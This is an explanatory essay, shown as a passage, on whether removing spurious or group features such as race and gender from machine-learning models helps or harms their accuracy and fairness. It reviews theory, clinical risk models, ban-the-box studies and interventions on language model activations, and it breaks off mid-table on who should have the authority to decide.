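Real networks can be more sensitive to errors in the edits. Alavi trained one to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where both the background and a watermark predicted the label. The edits replaced the backgrounds but left the watermarks. Pasting the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited pictures lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. So it matters who or what checks the edits, and the checker has to know what the core feature is.

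### Units that carry two concepts

Ablating a single unit can do the same kind of damage if the unit serves two functions, as researchers long believed neurons usually do. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixtures were a main reason researchers built sparse autoencoders, and Marks and colleagues could not tell which neurons to remove from their biography classifier.

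Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are less mixed than this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of mixed neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and, from preliminary checks of one language model, estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

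*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger model to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It still describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated functions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an inspector would have far more neurons to examine.

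These results make ablating neurons look safer, though less so than the percentages suggest. A neuron that responds mainly to one concept may also respond weakly to related ones, and related concepts are the ones an inspector most needs to separate. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for sea voyages in general. In a model trained on ordinary text, nursing and womanhood are related too. A neuron that responded strongly to women and weakly to nurses would count as having one main concept, yet ablating it could remove some evidence of the profession.

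Removing a neuron can also lower accuracy if the neuron does different jobs on different inputs, even if it rarely does two at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But their opening example is a neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about John the Evangelist. Ablation switches a neuron off for every input, so removing this one to stop a model from naming the program could also make the model worse at naming the evangelist.

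If neurons rarely do two unrelated jobs at once, suppressing them only for some inputs should be safer than always suppressing them. In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues proposed suppressing a feature only in inputs where the shortcut is active. An image with a watermark would go through the corrected model and an image without one through the original, so the correction could not reduce accuracy on the second image. According to Holstege and colleagues, the drawback is that a linear probe may still detect the concept. The method also needs a reliable way to tell when the shortcut is present, so someone must have identified it beforehand. It offers little protection when the shortcut and the core evidence occur together, as "she" and "RN" do in a nurse's biography.

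These neuron studies make damage from mixed neurons seem less likely than it did in 2023. But none of them removed a spurious feature and measured the effect on task accuracy, so they don't show how large the damage is.

### Cases missing from the training data

Khani and Liang's own contribution was to show that removal can raise the error even when the spurious feature adds no information and removing it leaves the core features intact. In their simplest example, a and b are core features, and the true rule for the label is

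y = 2a + 2b

The spurious feature is s = a + kb, where k is a constant. Anyone who knows a and b can calculate s, so s adds no information. The only training case has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2.

Many rules fit this one case. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier research had shown that common training methods tend towards such solutions. Without s, the fitted rule is

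ŷ = 2a

Since b was zero in training, it gets no weight. With s available, the model can split the work between a and s, giving each a weight of 1. This fits equally well, and the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. The rule is then

ŷ = a + s = 2a + kb

So including s gives b a weight of k, although the training data contain no evidence about b. The correct weight is 2. For a new case, the squared error is (2 − k)²b² with s and 4b² without it, so removing s raises the error exactly when k is between 0 and 4. At k = 2 the model with s has no error, and at k = 5 its squared error is 9b², more than twice the error without s.

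With three core features, removal can hurt one group and help another. Let

y = 2a + 2b + 2c
s = a + 2b − 2c

and let the only training case have a = 1 and the others zero. The model without s again learns ŷ = 2a. The model with s learns ŷ = a + s = 2a + 2b − 2c, which is right about b and has the wrong sign for c. The average squared errors are

with s: 16E[c²]
without s: 4E[(b + c)²]

In a group whose members differ only in b, removal raises the error from zero to 4E[b²]. In a group whose members differ only in c, it lowers the error from 16E[c²] to 4E[c²]. For a mixed group, removal does harm when

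E[b²] + 2E[bc] > 3E[c²]

Khani and Liang's description of this example has the two groups the wrong way round, but their general formula gives the result here.

That formula compares the parts of s and y that depend on directions the training data never covered. Call these parts S and Y, and let w be the weight that the model gives to s. Removing the feature raises the error when

w²E[S²] < 2wE[SY]

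In the two-feature example, w is 1, S is kb and Y is 2b, so the condition becomes k² < 4k. This means the spurious feature helps if it is related to the label in roughly the same way in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones.

An inspector can't tell whether removing a feature will help or hurt accuracy by looking only at the relationship between the feature, s, and the label, y. Khani and Liang prove that, apart from special cases, the same values of s and y can occur whether removal helps or hurts. In one of their examples, y = a + c and s = a + b − c − d. The two training points have (a, b, c, d) equal to (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Their labels are 1 and 0, but s is 1 for both, so the data are balanced in the sense that s carries no information about the label. The model without s learns ŷ = a, and the model with s learns ŷ = a − (c + d)/3.

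| Two test cases (a, b, c, d) | s | y | Mean squared error with s | Mean squared error without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| (0, −1, 1, −3) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Khani and Liang chose the first pair of test cases, and we can choose the second pair to get the opposite result. The values of s and y match the training data in both rows. Balancing a dataset by gender therefore does not guarantee that removing gender is harmless. The effect of removing it also depends on the other features and on which cases appear later.

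### Earrings, lipstick and identity terms

Khani and Liang then tested whether something similar happens in models trained on real data. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing lipstick. The full model also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings, a feature the researchers treated as spurious. They used 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column shows the results for a remedy they call robust self-training.

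| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it changed much more for some groups. It rose by up to 26 points for people for whom earrings had been a misleading clue and fell by 11 points for people with both earrings and lipstick. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs a large gain for a small group against smaller losses for larger groups.

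Removal looks better if someone might tamper with the feature. Khani and Liang also counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct whichever earrings label they supplied. By this measure, the full model was 66.7% accurate, while the model without the label was still 82.5% accurate.

The experiment removed an input, not an internal feature, and the photographs still showed the earrings. Ablating a latent for earrings would be a more drastic change, so these figures may not apply to it.

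In another experiment, Khani and Liang used Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. They replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a neutral placeholder and trained a model on 500 of the comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 percentage points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones. The model trained with the identity terms had evidently treated the word as a sign of toxicity, which helped it catch many toxic comments but also made it reject harmless ones.

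Some accuracy was also lost because certain comments are insulting to one group but not to another, and a model can't classify them reliably without the group's name. Some of the labels were also biased. Raters had marked as toxic a comment that said only that a user was gay. A model that classifies this comment as harmless loses accuracy, although this is the result that the people who removed the identity terms wanted. Before treating a drop in accuracy as a drawback, someone has to check whether the labels reflect the prejudice that the removal was meant to correct.

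### Learning from unlabelled cases

When the problem is a lack of varied training data, more data should help. Khani and Liang found that the gap between the two models shrank as they added labelled examples in a test with handwritten digits. Labels are expensive, but unlabelled cases are often plentiful, and robust self-training makes use of them in three steps:

1. Train a full model, including the spurious feature, on the labelled cases.
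2. Use it to predict labels for a large number of unlabelled cases.
3. Train a new model without the spurious feature to match both the real labels and the predicted ones.

In the example with two core features, the full model's rule comes to 2a + kb. Unlabelled cases in which b is not zero let the new model learn the weight k for b directly, so it makes the same predictions as the full model without using s. With the celebrity photographs, 50,000 unlabelled pictures raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, close to the full model's 83.5%. The gain was smaller for the toxic comments, from 89.0% to 89.6%, as expected if part of the loss came from missing information and biased labels, which unlabelled comments can't fix.

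This remedy makes sense only if the full model's predictions are worth copying. In the theory, the new model reproduces them exactly by reconstructing the influence of the spurious feature from the core features. That is harmless if the concern is that someone will tamper with s or that s will be unavailable. But if s is an applicant's sex and the objection is that sex should not affect the decision, the new model may have learned to use proxies for it. In the celebrity experiment, the new model's accuracy for people with earrings only was 58.7%, though the theory predicts it would match the full model's 33.3%. Khani and Liang report this difference without explaining it, so it would be unwise to rely on it for other data.

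### When another spurious feature takes over

Models often use several spurious features, and an inspector may recognise only some of them. Removing one can then make the model rely more on the rest. Khani and Liang show this with

y = 2a + 2b + 2c
s₁ = a − 3b
s₂ = a − 3c

and a single training case in which a is 1 and the others are zero. With both spurious features available, the smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each for a, s₁ and s₂. If we delete s₂, the two remaining inputs have to make up the difference, and the weight of s₁ rises from 2/3 to 1. The rule changes from 2a − 2b − 2c to 2a − 3b. The model's error on c is now half what it was, but its error on b has grown by a quarter.

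A small effect of this kind appeared in the celebrity photographs. A model that received labels for both hair colour and earrings was right for 37.0% of the people who wore earrings but no lipstick. Removing the hair colour lowered this to 33.3%.

Accuracy can also fall without any increase in the weights. In 2023 Li and colleagues described a "Whac-a-Mole" problem, in which fixing one shortcut makes another worse, and Alavi explains how it can arise from lost support. In Alavi's simplified model, each feature votes for a label with a strength equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right in training:

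strength = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose the bird itself is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 85%. Their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. Now take a photograph in which the background is misleading but the bird and the watermark are right. The total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73 = 0.99, and because it is positive, the model gets the right answer. If we remove the watermark, the total falls to −0.74 and the answer is wrong, because the background's strength has not changed and the bird alone is too weak to offset it.

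Alavi observed this drop in accuracy in a network trained on photographs of birds. Making the network ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Making it ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 85.8% when the network ignored the watermark, to 93.4% when it ignored the background, and to 98.2% when it ignored both. In the mathematical model, removing another shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

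By the same arithmetic, an inspector doesn't have to find every shortcut. In general, the core feature only has to be stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. If we remove only the background, the bird's 2.20 outweighs the watermark's 1.73 even when the watermark misleads. An inspector with limited time should therefore start with the strongest shortcuts. Stopping too early can lower accuracy. When Alavi gave the cat and dog photographs eight shortcuts and removed four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four misled.

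## How removing group information can make a model less fair

People who remove information about gender or race from a model usually want to make it fairer, and may accept some loss of accuracy to do so. But fairness has several conflicting definitions, so removing this information can make a model fairer by one definition and less fair by another.

### Three definitions of fairness

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 for someone with a disease, 0 for someone without it), R the risk that a model estimates and Ŷ the model's yes-or-no answer. A model satisfies demographic parity if it answers yes equally often in both groups:

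P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

It satisfies equalized odds if it answers yes equally often among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1

Sick people then have the same chance of detection in both groups, and healthy people have the same chance of a false alarm. Finally, a model is calibrated by group if its risk estimates are right in each group:

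P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for all r and a

For example, if the model gives people a 20% risk of having the disease, 20% of those people in each group have it.

Suppose the disease affects 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. A perfect test identifies exactly the people who have it. The test satisfies equalized odds and calibration, but it fails demographic parity because the rates of positive results in the two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Veitch and colleagues' two conditions for a classifier that ignores gender correspond to equalized odds and demographic parity, and they conflict for the same reason.

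### Erasing every trace of a group

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do. Even networks that learn only to detect disease tend to have activations that differ between groups, and researchers worried that models could use this information to discriminate. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) asked, in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, whether developers should therefore remove it, and concluded that they should not. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) developed the argument and tested it in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*

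A model turns an input into activations Z and calculates its answer from Z. Removing all information about group membership from Z gives Z the same distribution in both groups, so the model's answers also have the same distribution in both. The removal therefore forces demographic parity, an equal share of yes answers in each group, even if nobody chose that goal.

This leads to errors when the groups differ in prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Let π₀ and π₁ be the two prevalences and let q be the share of positive answers, which is now the same in both groups. Within a group, q can differ from the prevalence only if the model makes mistakes, so the error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

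e₀ ≥ |q − π₀| and e₁ ≥ |q − π₁|

Adding these gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. The table shows the best a model could do with 100 people in each group.

| Positive answers in each group | Sick people missed in group 0 | False alarms in group 1 | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 20% and 0% |
| 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 90 | 10% and 10% |
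| 30 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 90 | 0% and 20% |

The model also violates equalized odds in every row. In the first row, it detects a third of the sick people in group 0 and all of those in group 1.

Breast cancer is an extreme case because it is far more common in women than in men. Petersen and colleagues point out that a classifier would have to flag the same share of women and men to satisfy demographic parity. A good classifier flags a much larger share of women, so its predictions alone are evidence of a patient's sex.

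The proof assumes that group information is removed completely, but most methods remove only part of it. LEACE, for example, only makes the average activations of the two groups equal. A linear classifier will then give both groups the same average score, but the scores can still be distributed differently. Ablating a few latents removes even less. When removal is incomplete, the summed errors are at least the prevalence gap minus any remaining gap in positive answers. Parikh and colleagues checked this bound in 2,040 evaluations and found no exceptions.

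### Removing it within each outcome

A weaker requirement is that Z have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. A probe applied only to sick patients, or only to healthy ones, could then not tell the groups apart. Meeting this requirement guarantees equalized odds and still lets the model flag more people in the group with more disease.

The risk scores will generally not be calibrated within each group. Suppose 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 have the disease, and in both groups 20% of sick people and 10% of healthy people receive a certain score. Out of 100 people in group 0, 6 sick and 7 healthy people get that score, so 46% of those with the score have the disease. In group 1, 2 sick and 9 healthy people get it, so only 18% have the disease. A doctor who interpreted the score the same way for everyone would misjudge the risk for at least one group.

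This method can also erase differences that matter for treatment. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the model has to give a severe case in that group the same activations as a milder case in the other. Two patients in similar physical condition may then receive different risk estimates because of their group, which is what people usually remove group information to prevent.

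Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of removal with ordinary training on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the prevalence gaps between groups, they discarded half of one group's positive examples. This was the group with lower prevalence in the tabular data and women in the X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

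The table shows results for Dutch census records and for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far their average risk estimate is from their true rate.

| Data and method | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, complete removal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
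| Dutch census, removal within outcomes | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Oedema, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema, complete removal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema, removal within outcomes | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the census records, complete removal achieved demographic parity, but it made the equalized-odds gap six times as large and greatly reduced accuracy. On the X-rays, it halved the equalized-odds gap and barely affected accuracy, though calibration got worse. The results followed almost the same pattern on the second X-ray task, detecting an enlarged heart.

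The X-ray results may have been better partly because the removal was incomplete. A probe identified the patient's group with an AUROC of 0.98 before removal and still 0.62 afterwards. The ordinary model had also encoded the group far more strongly than accurate prediction required, so there was excess information to remove. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removal because their methods also left some group information in place. They recommend reducing group information to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate and fair.

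Results on the other tabular datasets mostly resembled those on the Dutch one, with two exceptions. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, complete removal reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.15 to 0.11. On a dataset about crime in American communities, removal within outcomes raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, perhaps because one group had fewer than 80 examples.

Removing group information within outcomes also preserves fairness better when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups and tested them on data with a large prevalence gap. With complete removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized-odds gap stayed small with removal within outcomes, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

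Biased labels can be a reason to prefer complete removal. Suppose police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. Arrest records then exaggerate the difference in crime, and a model with equalized odds relative to those records can reproduce the exaggeration. Someone who distrusts the labels, or who wants to divide a scarce resource equally between groups, has a reason to want demographic parity. An inspector who decides how thoroughly to remove gender is therefore also choosing between definitions of fairness.

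### Race in predictions of cancer

Hospitals face a similar choice about whether to include race in formulas that estimate patients' risks. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied how to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States who had never had it. About 69% of the adults were Black and the rest were white.

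Having a close relative with colorectal cancer is a known risk factor for the disease. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report one (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them went on to develop the disease. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, found similar gaps in medical records, where the availability and completeness of family history differed by race, sex and language. A record that mentions no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one.

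Zink and colleagues built two models from the same information about age, sex, habits and earlier screening, but included the participant's race in only one. The race-blind model had to multiply the odds of cancer by the same number, 1.26, for everyone who reported a family history. The model with race multiplied them by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, it gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants.

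Adding race to the model hardly improved its ranking of patients by risk. AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. But it raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The race-blind model had underestimated their risk and overestimated that of white participants, so using it to decide whom to screen would have directed some tests away from Black patients who needed them.

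Unreported family history can explain only part of the 38% difference in odds. If 8.4% of the Black participants who reported no family history really had one, and it multiplied their odds by 1.8, the average odds for the whole group would be only about 7% higher. Zink and colleagues also mention unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors. Race was useful to the model because it carried information about several things missing from the data, so it should become less useful as the data improve.

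A second cancer study, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023), had less clear results. The researchers followed 4,230 patients in California after surgery to see whose cancer returned. They compared a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them, and counted patients as high-risk if their estimated risk was at least 5%.

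| Group | Recurrences missed without race | Recurrences missed with race | False alarms without race | False alarms with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Including race reduced the largest difference between groups in missed recurrences from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but raised the largest difference in false alarms from 5.6 to 17.8. Equalized odds requires both differences to be zero, so neither model is clearly better by that standard. Khor and colleagues consider a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, which is a good argument for including race, but the reduction in the missed-recurrence difference was small and statistically uncertain. The stronger evidence for including race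 is that it made the risk estimates for Black patients much better calibrated.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

Some uses of race in medicine delay care for patients who need it. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the usual calculation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. This made their kidneys look healthier and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. If a clinic put patients on a transplant list once their estimate fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had to wait, because the adjustment raised it to about 21.

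The evidence for removing this adjustment is mixed, although many people defend the change. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which the calculation without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for white patients. It also made the racial difference in the risk of kidney failure look smaller, which could distract from a real disparity.

Accuracy alone therefore does not explain why people react differently to the two uses of race. In the colorectal study by Zink and colleagues, including race raised the estimated risk of Black patients, making them more likely to be screened. In the kidney calculation, it made them appear to need less care. Someone who considers delayed treatment the more serious harm could consistently keep race in the first model and remove it from the second. But that choice depends on a judgment about which errors matter most, and underestimating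 kidney function can also lead to inappropriate care.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

A rule can also withhold information from people. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped this would help Black men find work, because Black men are more likely than other men to have a record.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively black or white. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one, so the question clearly hurt people with records. But among employers that had to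 remove the question, white applicants' advantage over similar black applicants grew from 7% more callbacks to 43% more.

Employers could no longer see who had a record, so they apparently guessed from race. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race, and a rough calculation supports them. If employers reacted to a suspected record exactly as they had to a known one, they would have had to assume that about 65% of black applicants had records to produce such a large increase in the gap, even if they assumed that no white applicants did.

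In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen compared employment in places that adopted such laws at different times. The laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men. People with criminal records may still have gained, as Michigan Law notes in its account of Agan and Starr's experiment. But Starr said there that the policy had "backfired" as a way of increasing black men's access to employment.

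If developers removed a machine learning model's feature for criminal records and then retrained it, the model could likewise rely more on names and postcodes. Removing names and postcodes as well would prevent this, but black applicants without a criminal record would still be unable to show that they had none.

### Race and gender in language models that screen applicants

The hiring laws removed a fact about the individual and left race visible. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead removed race and gender information from language models and left the rest of the résumé intact. They gave several models real résumés, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether the company should interview the applicant.

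Almost none of the models discriminated when a simple prompt told them not to. Adding realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, led to differences of up to 12% in interview rates, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from the description of Meta had little effect.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the models whose weights were public. They first averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference, which gave a direction u for race and another for gender. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit changes each activation v to

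v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

so that every applicant has the same position, b. They applied this at every word and every layer. The remaining differences in interview rates were usually under 1% and always under 2.5%.

The edit also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured applicants connected to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those connected to Georgetown or Emory. The directions used in the edit came from an artificial dataset with no résumés, so the edit seems to have affected a fairly general representation of race.

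Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Setting the position to zero instead of b severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, possibly because zero was far from the activations of either group.

Removing information about race and gender suits this task. The résumés were identical apart from the signs of race or gender, so no difference in ability could justify a difference in interview rates. The prompts had told the models to ignore these attributes, so the edit enforced a rule the user had already chosen. Someone who wanted to favour applicants from groups that had suffered discrimination might object to the rule, but the models had applied that preference without any instruction to do so. The experiment does not show whether the edited models chose better employees, because MMLU does not measure hiring decisions.

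### Race in language models that read medical notes

Results were weaker in medicine, where race correlates with real differences in disease. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for race in two Gemma-2 models. They trained a probe to predict from hospital notes whether a patient was Black or white. The most informative latent responded to "African American", but in the notes also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Some of its other triggers, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, really are more common among Black patients.

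When the researchers artificially strengthened this latent, the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening the latents for white patients had little effect. This is alarming, but strengthening the latent is not quite the same as changing only the patient's race, because the latent also responds to incarceration and violence. Race never appeared in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring, so reading a model's explanations would not have revealed the problem in either case.

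Ahsan and Wallace then tested ablation, first by asking the models to invent typical patients with a given condition. Ablation reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46% for cocaine use, and from 85% to 52% for high blood pressure in pregnancy. A prompt that warned against stereotypes helped less.

On more realistic tasks, ablation had almost no effect. The models had to judge from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or decide whether a patient in pain should receive medication. The researchers ablated seven race-related latents in one model and nine in the other, and the models' preference for "yes" or "no" changed by at most 2.9%. Ablating latents in five layers at once was no better. On these tasks, telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tests and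 overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many medical concepts in the realistic tasks. Removing race would then also remove some of those concepts, and an inspector would have to decide whether each one was medical evidence or a proxy for race. Ahsan and Wallace do not want demographic parity here, because a model could satisfy it only by ignoring relevant symptoms that are more common in one group.

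The hiring study may have had more success because its edit covered every layer, or because race is easier to separate from a résumé than from a medical history. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### Questions that require noticing a difference

Most tests of fairness in language models would not detect harm from removing too much group information. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of these tests and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 by treating all groups alike. They therefore wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, in half of which the correct answer distinguishes between two groups. One asks which item a shop that bans headwear may forbid an applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires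 employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

They used two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the groups differ and the model picks the right one, and let N be the total number of such questions. Let F be the number of questions on which the groups should be treated alike but the model picks one of them anyway. Then

difference awareness = A / N
contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

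A model that always chose a group, and chose the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on difference awareness. If half the questions had no right group, it would score only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B did almost perfectly on earlier fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 here. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. Given such a prompt, some models switched from correctly answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

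Half of the questions concern facts and the other half concern values, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more Black managers. A low score on the values questions may mean only that the model's answers reflect different values from those in the answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which sets of questions to apply. A low score on the factual questions is harder to dismiss, because a model that gets the law wrong is less useful to everyone, including people who want it to treat all groups alike.

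In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the value questions with ten models, some of them much newer. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Asking a model whether group differences mattered before asking for its answer gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons.

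But part of the gain may come from models simply distinguishing between groups more often. In the first step, eight of the ten models labeled group differences as relevant on at least 96% of the recruitment questions, when the correct share was half.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found the neurons in seven models whose activity rose most when they told the model that differences mattered. Ablating these neurons lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, much more than ablating random ones. An inspector who saw such a neuron active whenever a model treated two groups differently could easily mistake it for prejudice and do harm by removing it. Karvonen and Marks did not test their edited models for difference awareness, so nobody knows whether removing the race and gender directions would reduce it.

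### What separates the cases

| What people removed | Main effect | Did the groups differ in ways that mattered to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender directions, from matched résumés | Nearly equal interview rates | No, by design |
| Race, from colorectal cancer risk | Fewer Black people among those at high risk | Yes, in disease and in the quality of the data |
| Race, from kidney function | Earlier access to care for Black patients, possibly less accurate estimates | Disputed |
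| Criminal records, from application forms | A larger racial gap in callbacks | Less than employers seem to have believed |

Removal worked best where the groups did not differ in anything relevant to the decision. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration can then all hold at once. Removal did harm where group membership provided information that was missing elsewhere, or where a decision-maker could guess at what was missing. In both cases, better information about individuals would help more than hiding their group. For example, a complete family history would make race less useful to a cancer model, and proof of a clean record protects an applicant from an employer's assumptions.

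The texts that activate a latent for race don't show whether removing it would make the model more or less fair, so someone has to compare the model's errors in each group with and without the latent. That comparison requires data on group membership. An organisation that stopped recording race to be fair therefore couldn't check whether removing race from its model had made the model fairer. Zink and colleagues could show that the race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk only because they knew which participants were Black.

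## Who should have the authority to decide

Comparing a model's errors with and without a feature shows what removing it would do, but someone still has to decide whether to remove it. A person who calls a feature spurious may be answering any of three questions:

1. What does the feature represent?
2. Will it mislead the model where people use it?
3. May the model use it?

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks surgeons applying for a job, and an inspector finds a latent that seems to respond to paediatrics. An interpretability researcher can test whether it responds to the specialty or only to women who treat children. A statistician can check whether the ranking predicts surgeons' later work better with or without the latent. But neither result determines whether the hospital may rank people lower for working in a specialty that more women choose.

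People are competent to answer a question if they are likely to get it right. They are entitled to answer it if others have reason to accept their answer as binding, even when they disagree. A surgeon usually knows better than a patient whether an operation will work, but the patient decides whether to have it.

| Question | What would help to answer it | Who is competent | Who is entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
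| What does the feature represent? | The inputs that activate it, and the effects of ablating it | Interpretability researchers, with help from people who know the subject | Anyone who can produce the evidence |
| Will it mislead the model in use? | Errors in each group and place, with and without the feature | Statisticians and domain experts who have local data | Anyone who can produce the evidence, but not the seller alone |
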